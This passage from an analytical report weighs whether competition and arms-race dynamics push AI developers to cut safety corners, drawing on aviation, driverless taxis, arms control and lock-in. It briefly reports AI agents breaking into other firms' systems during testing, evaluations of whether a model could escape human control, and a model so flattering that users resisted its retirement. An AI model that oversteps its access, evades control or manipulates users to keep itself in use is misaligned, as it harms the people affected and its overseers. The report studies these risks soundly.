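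A congressional investigation published in 2020 found that competition had affected safety decisions. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest, a large customer, $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

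The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the case to argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. It also cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Both companies were giants before their scandals and still are. The page is advocacy for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, but it is right that neither company disappeared.

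The company did incur roughly $20 billion in direct costs, though, and Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2024. Airlines couldn't all switch, because only two companies make most of the world's large airliners and Airbus had a waiting list of several years. If only a few developers can supply frontier models, their customers could likewise find it hard to leave after an accident.

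### How flying became safer

The MAX was an exception to commercial aviation's very good safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The later period includes both MAX crashes.

Airline passengers rely on other people to check that aircraft are safe, rather than comparing aircraft themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that consumers can't assess the safety of aviation software, and expect them to have the same trouble with complex AI models. Independent investigators examine each serious crash and publish the cause, so every airline and manufacturer can learn from one company's mistake. Regulators can ground an aircraft, and airlines know that a crash will be on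 the news within the hour.

Manufacturers and airlines are also more exposed to the harm from their own failures than most companies are. A crash can kill the airline's customers and crew and destroy an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars. By contrast, when an AI model helps a stranger write a scam, the developer's staff and property are unharmed.

### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis are a useful test because they are an AI product, they can kill people, and companies with different attitudes to safety competed in the same cities. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, GM's driverless car company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

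California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. According to Scientific American, an internal review found that Cruise had valued rapid expansion over safety and had no chief safety officer. GM stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

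Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept expanding. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but an outside study found almost the same reduction in injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The study excluded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

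In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the driverless-car company Waymo with Cruise, with Uber, which had to sell its driverless unit, and with Tesla, which faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They find that the safer companies were more successful, and they think safety was part of the reason.

That is plausible for Cruise, since losing its permits set it back badly. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start, in 2009, and a very rich parent company. GM said it left the business because of the cost and growing competition. We also can't compare the companies' crash rates, because only Waymo publishes how many driverless miles it covers, according to IIHS.

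Customers also had little to do with Cruise's failure. The woman under the taxi was a pedestrian, so Cruise's passengers might well have kept riding. The company suffered a serious loss for harming an outsider because of California's decision, which came 22 days after the accident. The state could act quickly because it already required a permit for driverless taxis and because there was video of the accident.

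### Valuable technologies that people have declined

People sometimes refuse a technology altogether. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated:

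| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics committees |

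These cases are strong evidence that people don't always build valuable technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this mainly to social norms, often backed by regulation. If a drug company had infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics, it might not have survived the scandal. Limits on use also slowed development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, but from around 1970 rules and protests reduced the number of new plants, and that progress slowed.

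It isn't clear who could have profited from these technologies, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a weakness of the evidence. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but nobody could charge them for it. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing a month or two sooner. But AI developers charge their customers directly and have investors who expect enormous profits, so they have much more reason to go ahead than anyone had with geoengineering.

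It's also far from clear that people were choosing safety in these cases. If the estimates are right, refusing nuclear power and deliberate infection trials led to many deaths. AI Impacts suggests that such refusals happen partly because regulators are blamed for approving something harmful, but hardly at all for blocking something good. Public fear can therefore stop a technology without being a good guide to how dangerous it is.

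### Why nobody has cloned a person

Human cloning looks like a clear case of restraint. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, governments rushed to ban human cloning. STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. Its curious no one has tried* (2020) notes that nobody had even tried it yet. Futurism cites a count of 46 countries that ban all cloning and 32 more that ban it for producing children. In many others it is still legal. One well-known claim to have cloned a baby is widely believed to be a hoax, according to Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*

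Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes an old forecast that rich people's demand for clones would soon create a supply, probably in secret at first. The forecast was wrong, and its reasoning resembles the argument that somebody will always build dangerous AI.

But demand for human cloning was probably never strong. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says nobody has really suggested a good reason to clone a person. A clone would be a baby with another person's genes, and would take as long as any other child to grow up. A company or country that cloned people would gain no advantage over one that didn't, so nobody had to fear falling behind.

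Human cloning would also be terrible for the women involved. According to Futurism, scientists who cloned two monkeys used 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers and achieved only six pregnancies. At that rate, a single human baby would take more than 200 eggs and about 30 surrogates. Most of the surrogates would not become pregnant, and some would miscarry. Anyone trying this secretly would have trouble finding enough volunteers.

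Editing the genes of embryos is a better test of restraint because the incentive is stronger. Parents might want it to prevent disease, and a scientist could become famous by doing it first. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV, although most experts thought it was far too early. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. The norm against doing this probably stopped many other scientists, but one person was able to break it, and a norm against building dangerous AI would have the same weakness.

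### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the usual pattern, in which markets and regulators end up rewarding safety wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They agree that companies often compete by cutting corners, as American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early aviation companies did. In their view, these companies cut corners because they could leave the cost of accidents to other people, and they stopped once regulators made them pay. They expect the same approach to work for AI, with different rules for each industry.

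They also argue that organisations don't give a new system important work until it has proved itself on less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owner would send it back for repair long before letting it run a factory. In a May 2026 discussion of their argument, Thompson said that a new technology normally goes through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

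History supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It describes aviation well, and Cruise's failure fits it too. They name social media as an exception, because it is so hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Leaded petrol fits their argument least well, because regulation ended its use only after generations of children had breathed the exhaust.

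Their mechanism works only if people notice the harm, trace it to a product, and can recover from it. Many AI errors meet all three conditions, but scams written with AI are hard to trace, and a catastrophe could be too large to learn from. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controlling AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough. Askell and colleagues also note that the public may suffer serious harm while waiting to see which systems fail.

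Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, because nobody yet knows whether the risk is real. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and note that developers already test for it. Developers can also inspect a model's internals and use AI to detect deception and strengthen other defences.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. AI agents broke into other companies' systems but did little lasting damage, and the developers paused and tightened their controls, which looks like normal learning from accidents. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had yet decided to trust them with important work. Giving AI systems small tasks before large ones doesn't protect people from a system that can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it.

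Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how fast people adopt AI. They accept that regulation might come too late if adoption were very rapid, but they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential work. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. These facts make the slow correction of earlier industries a less reassuring precedent, though they don't prove that regulators will fail.

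### When the safer product won

The three products that caused serious harm differ in ways that help explain how long people went on using them:

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise's taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could soon see the harm | Only among factory workers | Yes | Yes |
| They could trace it to the product | Not among the public, for decades | Yes, within weeks | Yes, from video |
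| The company bore much of the cost | No | Partly, at around $20 billion | Yes, it lost its permits |
| Customers had an alternative | Yes, but the companies denied it | Yes, but with a long wait | Yes, Waymo or a human driver |
| An independent authority was ready to act | No | Only after the second crash | Yes |
| Time from the first serious accident until use stopped | About 62 years in the US | Four and a half months | Three weeks |

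Some AI products resemble Cruise's taxis. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer knows within hours, can usually tell which agent did it, and can switch to another. An AI companion that gradually makes people lonelier is more like leaded petrol, since users enjoy it and no one can say when the harm happened.

The table can't show how often the safer product wins, because people choose cases like these with hindsight. AI Impacts finds its examples partly by brainstorming for technologies that people resisted, so its list leaves out the tempting ones that people adopted. Leaded petrol is famous because somebody eventually measured the damage. Other products may have done harm that nobody has traced, and experts certainly feared many that turned out to be harmless. Any such list also excludes technologies that would have killed everyone, because nobody would have been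 left to compile it.

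## What arms races show

Unlike companies that sell cars or aircraft, which compete for customers, governments that build weapons compete with enemies. A government may accept a weapon it knows to be dangerous because it is more afraid of an enemy having one first. If AI development is a race of this kind, citizens' dislike of dangerous systems may do little to prevent their deployment.

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defines an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that have conflicting aims or fear each other. He doesn't count the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as a race, because it wasn't a response to any particular rival. Other scholars add a numerical threshold. Michael Wallace (1979), for example, looked for growth in military spending of more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4–5%.

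Arms races don't always lead to war. Huntington listed 13 since 1840, including the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was still going on. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors classed five of the other twelve as ending in war, three in arms control and four as petering out. The races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out lasted 20. War cuts a race short, so these averages are only weak evidence that long races are safer. The editors also classed the naval race between Britain and Germany as petering out in 1912, although the two countries went to war two years later.

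### The security dilemma

Countries can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. When a government builds missiles purely for defence, its neighbour has more missiles to fear and builds its own. Both end up poorer and no safer. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure.

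Suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The table shows how much you value each outcome if you govern one of them, and the other government's values mirror yours:

| | The other country holds back | The other country arms |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You arm** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, you do better by arming, whatever the other country does. You get 4 instead of 3 if it doesn't arm, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The other government reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by not arming. Promises not to arm don't help, since each side gains by breaking them.

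A *stag hunt* is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who may each be tempted to chase a hare instead. Here arming alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapon is expensive or might harm its owner, so you would rather hold back if the other country does too. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think the other country is more than 50% likely to do the same. Carlsmith's two countries, which could each rush to build superintelligence or wait, were in a stag hunt.

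In a stag hunt, countries will hold back if they are confident enough that the other will too. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret weapons programme early enough for you to recover some of the lost ground, so that holding back while the other country arms is worth 0.5 to you instead of 0. You should then hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other country will. In a prisoner's dilemma, that change wouldn't affect your choice, because arming is still better for you whatever the other country does. There, inspections would also have to make cheating worse for a country than holding back, for example by giving the victim time to retaliate.

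Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it could provoke a war between great powers, and the winner might lose control of the system. Two governments that put survival first should therefore prefer that neither races.

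As in Carlsmith's example, this holds only if both governments believe in the danger. If one thinks winning alone is worth 4, it will race, and the other then does better by racing too. Arming isn't a mistake in such a case. Glaser argues more generally in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a build-up can be a state's best policy if its situation requires one, and that the danger comes from arming when it doesn't.

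### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

Many of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942, Germany gave up on building a bomb in time for the war. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from having one. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested a bomb in July and supplied the two that the United States dropped on Japan in August.

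The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

This is weaker evidence that races can't be stopped than it may seem, because the United States was still at war. Its officials had also discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, so the country's leaders had never been thinking only of Germany. But it shows that people who start a project because of a rival can find other reasons to finish it. A government or company that says it is racing only because of a rival would be more believable if it promised in advance to slow down if the rival turned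 out to be far behind. Anthropic's policy includes such a promise.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

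The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles ready to use, and the United States had dozens. The early estimates were mostly based on what Soviet factories could produce, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles.

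The Kennedy administration knew within its first year that the missile gap didn't exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By around the end of the decade, the Soviets had caught up. The false estimate helped to start a real missile race, though there were other causes.

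### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them seem unnecessary. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned developing, making or stockpiling them. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

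The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From about 1973, the government hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

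Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the programme and corrected that belief, but biological weapons are hard to inspect for because laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines. AI has a similar problem, since the computers that train a useful model can also train a dangerous one.

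The leak also shows that a country may continue a weapons programme that endangers its own people. The anthrax killed Soviet citizens, and the programme went on for more than a decade afterwards.

### Limits that held

In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although the technology already existed. The United States cancelled a laser rifle it was developing, and China later stopped making a blinding laser it had offered for sale. More than 100 countries have joined the ban, and no army has made such lasers a regular weapon.

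This treaty has no inspectors either, so something else must explain why it held. Blinding lasers offered armies little that guns didn't, and nobody yet relied on them. The ban also allows lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy, so countries gave up very little by joining. Widespread use would also leave many people blind, which would be hard to hide.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test because countries value them highly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Much of this fall came from the end of the Cold War, but verification made it easier to agree on limits. The first American and Soviet limits, in 1972, covered missile launchers that each side could count by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, the two countries destroyed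 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory.

Verification can reveal cheating but can't force a country to stop. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Whether the United States and China are in an AI race

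American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many examples. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 states that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most mental work.

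The case for calling AI competition a race depends largely on how long a lead would last. If AI could rapidly improve itself, a country that was a few months ahead might pull much further ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes fears that such a country could find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, which would leave the rival without a nuclear deterrent. Other analysts expect countermeasures to prevent this. But even an unfounded fear could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

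Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objects to the label "arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he applies Wallace's test and finds that military spending on AI is far too small to pass. An estimate for 2020 put it at $5 billion, or about 0.7% of the US defence budget. In an interview with Rodriguez, he puts the share at roughly 1%. Scharre thinks countries are in a security dilemma over AI, and that merely believing they are in a race could lead them to skip testing.

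His figures are good evidence against calling AI competition an arms race, but weaker evidence against calling it a race at all. Private companies spend most of the money on AI, so a test based on defence budgets can't detect a race between them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a US–Chinese race for global dominance largely "a fiction", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost all the people who promote the strong version of this story are Westerners. Many of them benefit from it through investments or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research he co-wrote, describes how technology companies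 have spread the idea of a US–Chinese race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

The claim that countries are in an AI race may be true even if it serves the interests of those making it, and it could become true because people believe it. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one country invests more because it thinks it is in a race, the other may see this as a threat and speed up. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China didn't appear determined to race to superintelligence.

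### How far behind China is

The best public American and Chinese models are close in capability. Sebastian Raschka, in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models that anyone could use. In October, Epoch AI had put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers every model the two countries have, because leading American companies keep stronger models for internal use and China's Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed.

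China is probably much further behind in making chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, because his government restricts chip sales to China and had just tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

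A lead in AI also tends not to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. This weakens the argument that any pause would hand the lead to China.

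### China's own safety measures

Chinese developers have recently begun to take more visible precautions. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card with outside evaluations of extreme risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to test whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These companies had a lot of room for improvement. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

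The Chinese government is moving in the same direction. It plans a law covering AI from development to use, and in September it added loss of control to its framework of AI risks. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason for caution, because AI that nobody controls could threaten the party's power.

That motive applies to AI that might escape the Party's control, but much less to models that help criminals abroad. Bessent says people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. China may therefore be a good partner in preventing loss of control but a poor one in preventing misuse.

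### The incident channel and the November summit

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. But the visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

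The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent an accident from looking like an attack, though it doesn't limit either side's weapons. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the American government could quickly explain what had happened. This would help only if the American government knew about the break-in and the Chinese government believed the explanation. Neither government would learn from the channel how fast the other is developing AI, which is the assurance they would need in order to slow down.

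Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a more general statement by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. Thorbecke calls the agreement Bessent described "the lowest imaginable bar", but it goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

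### Where the comparison with weapons fails

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies aren't building weapons, although armed forces buy their models. Scharre compares AI to electricity, which has thousands of uses. A country that gave up blinding lasers lost almost nothing, but one that limited AI might give up medical research and economic growth as well as military power. A broad limit on AI would therefore be harder to agree on than most arms control. But governments can regulate companies at home without waiting for a treaty, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main race is between American companies, American law could slow much of it.

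A missile in its silo mostly threatens the enemy, but a misaligned AI system could harm the country that built it before anyone had used it on a rival. If governments take this danger seriously, the AI race should be more like a stag hunt than the nuclear race was.

However, armed forces are used to accepting some danger to their own people. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Four crashes killed 30 people during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so an armed force may cut tests short even when no rival is close behind.

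Software is also much harder to count than missiles. Satellite photographs ended fears of a missile gap, but they can't show how capable a model is or whether its developer has trained it to attack computer networks. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and even go to war with each expecting to win.

Two governments could verify a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on what models can do, because the largest data centres are big enough to see from space and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. They would still need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, which look the same from outside whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. They would also have to lower the limit over time, as researchers learned to get more from the same chips.

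## Whether a deployed system can be withdrawn

Even if governments agreed to limit new AI systems, they would still have to deal with those already in use. A bad choice of system does less damage if people can reverse it, but by the time they try, they may have built habits, jobs and software around that system. *Lock-in* occurs when leaving a technology is so difficult or expensive that users stay even when a better one exists.

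### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Lock-in can happen without anybody making a mistake. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines two new technologies and two kinds of user, who arrive one at a time in random order. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B. Each adoption makes that technology better for later users, for example because engineers learn from experience with it. Each user picks whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

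Suppose that A and B are AI agents for accounting, and that half of all firms lean towards each. This is what the agents are worth to a firm before anyone has bought one:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that leans towards A | 100 | 75 |
| Firm that leans towards B | 75 | 100 |

Each sale of an agent adds 10 to its value for later buyers. Each firm buys the agent it prefers until one agent is three sales ahead. If A gets that lead, its sales have added 30 more to its value than B's have, which outweighs the 25 by which some firms prefer B. Every later firm then buys A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets three sales ahead.

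The order in which firms arrive therefore decides the winner. The contest lasts nine sales on average. The agents start with equal chances, but if the first firm buys A, A's chance of winning rises to two thirds. A would also have a two-thirds chance before any sales were made if its supporters kept buying it until B was six sales ahead. A product that people strongly prefer is thus more likely to lock them in, whether or not it is good for them.

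Suppose that 15 firms have bought A and five have bought B when someone discovers a fault in A that costs each user 50. The next firm would still gain more from A than from B, by 75 if it leans towards A and by 25 if it leans towards B. But if all 20 firms had bought B, the next firm would be better off than it is now, whichever way it leans. A tax on A of just over 75 would send every new customer to B. If the government waited until ten more firms had bought A, the tax would have to exceed 175.

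In the model, buyers can't wait and nobody can cut prices to win customers, so it leaves out some ways of escaping lock-in. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out. But Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, presumably because buyers prefer the technology they expect to win.

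### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the letters on his typewriter around 1870 to stop the metal bars from jamming. Later machines didn't need that arrangement. But typists had learned it, so employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

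Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), they explain why they doubt the Navy study. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself. The study also measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY typists' measured improvement by almost half. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists practiced on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than similar typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

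If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad product. But their evidence also shows that typists who switched keyboards needed about 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed, and a slightly better keyboard might never have saved them that much time.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also resist a withdrawal because they are fond of a product. OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o is the clearest example in AI so far:

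| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it, and GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT for most users |
| 8 August 2025 | Sam Altman promises to bring it back |
| 12 August 2025 | All paying users have it again |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement, when 0.1% of users still choose it each day |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
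| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI is due to close the main remaining versions to software makers |

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users got no notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*), and many disliked GPT-5's colder manner. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that this backlash forced OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

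In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest against GPT-4o's withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they don't show how many users objected. But they suggest that a small, vocal group may be enough to make a company hesitate to withdraw a model.

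The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went better for OpenAI, which gave two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026) and had by then made newer models warmer in response to the protests. The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did.

OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o in August 2025 to simplify the choice of models, so its decision to bring the model back doesn't show that it would restore one it considered dangerous. It had withdrawn the flattering update of April 2025 within days. Wu describes how, from September, ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had picked GPT-4o. A company can therefore withdraw a model from its riskiest uses before withdrawing it entirely.

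VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the protests were evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That is plausible for some users, and it could happen without the model planning anything. But people also protest when they suddenly lose a useful tool.

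Some users still haven't accepted the loss of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were building their own imitations before the retirement. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a campaigner asked OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the model's parameters, which would make it impossible for anyone to withdraw GPT-4o again.

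### Dependence at work

Switching AI models is often easy. OpenRouter's customers move quickly to newer models, and even the Pentagon, which has complicated security rules, replaced Claude in most of its classified work in a little over six months. This is strong evidence that customers are not locked in to a single model.

Switching still takes some work. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires most models that software makers use, so that they can test a replacement and move their products over. It makes an exception for safety concerns, which might force customers to switch much faster. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. But the companies that stayed may have done so because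 they were satisfied, not because switching was hard.

Stopping the use of AI altogether is probably much harder, which matters if all the leading models share a fault. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that people can lose skills within months of getting an AI assistant.

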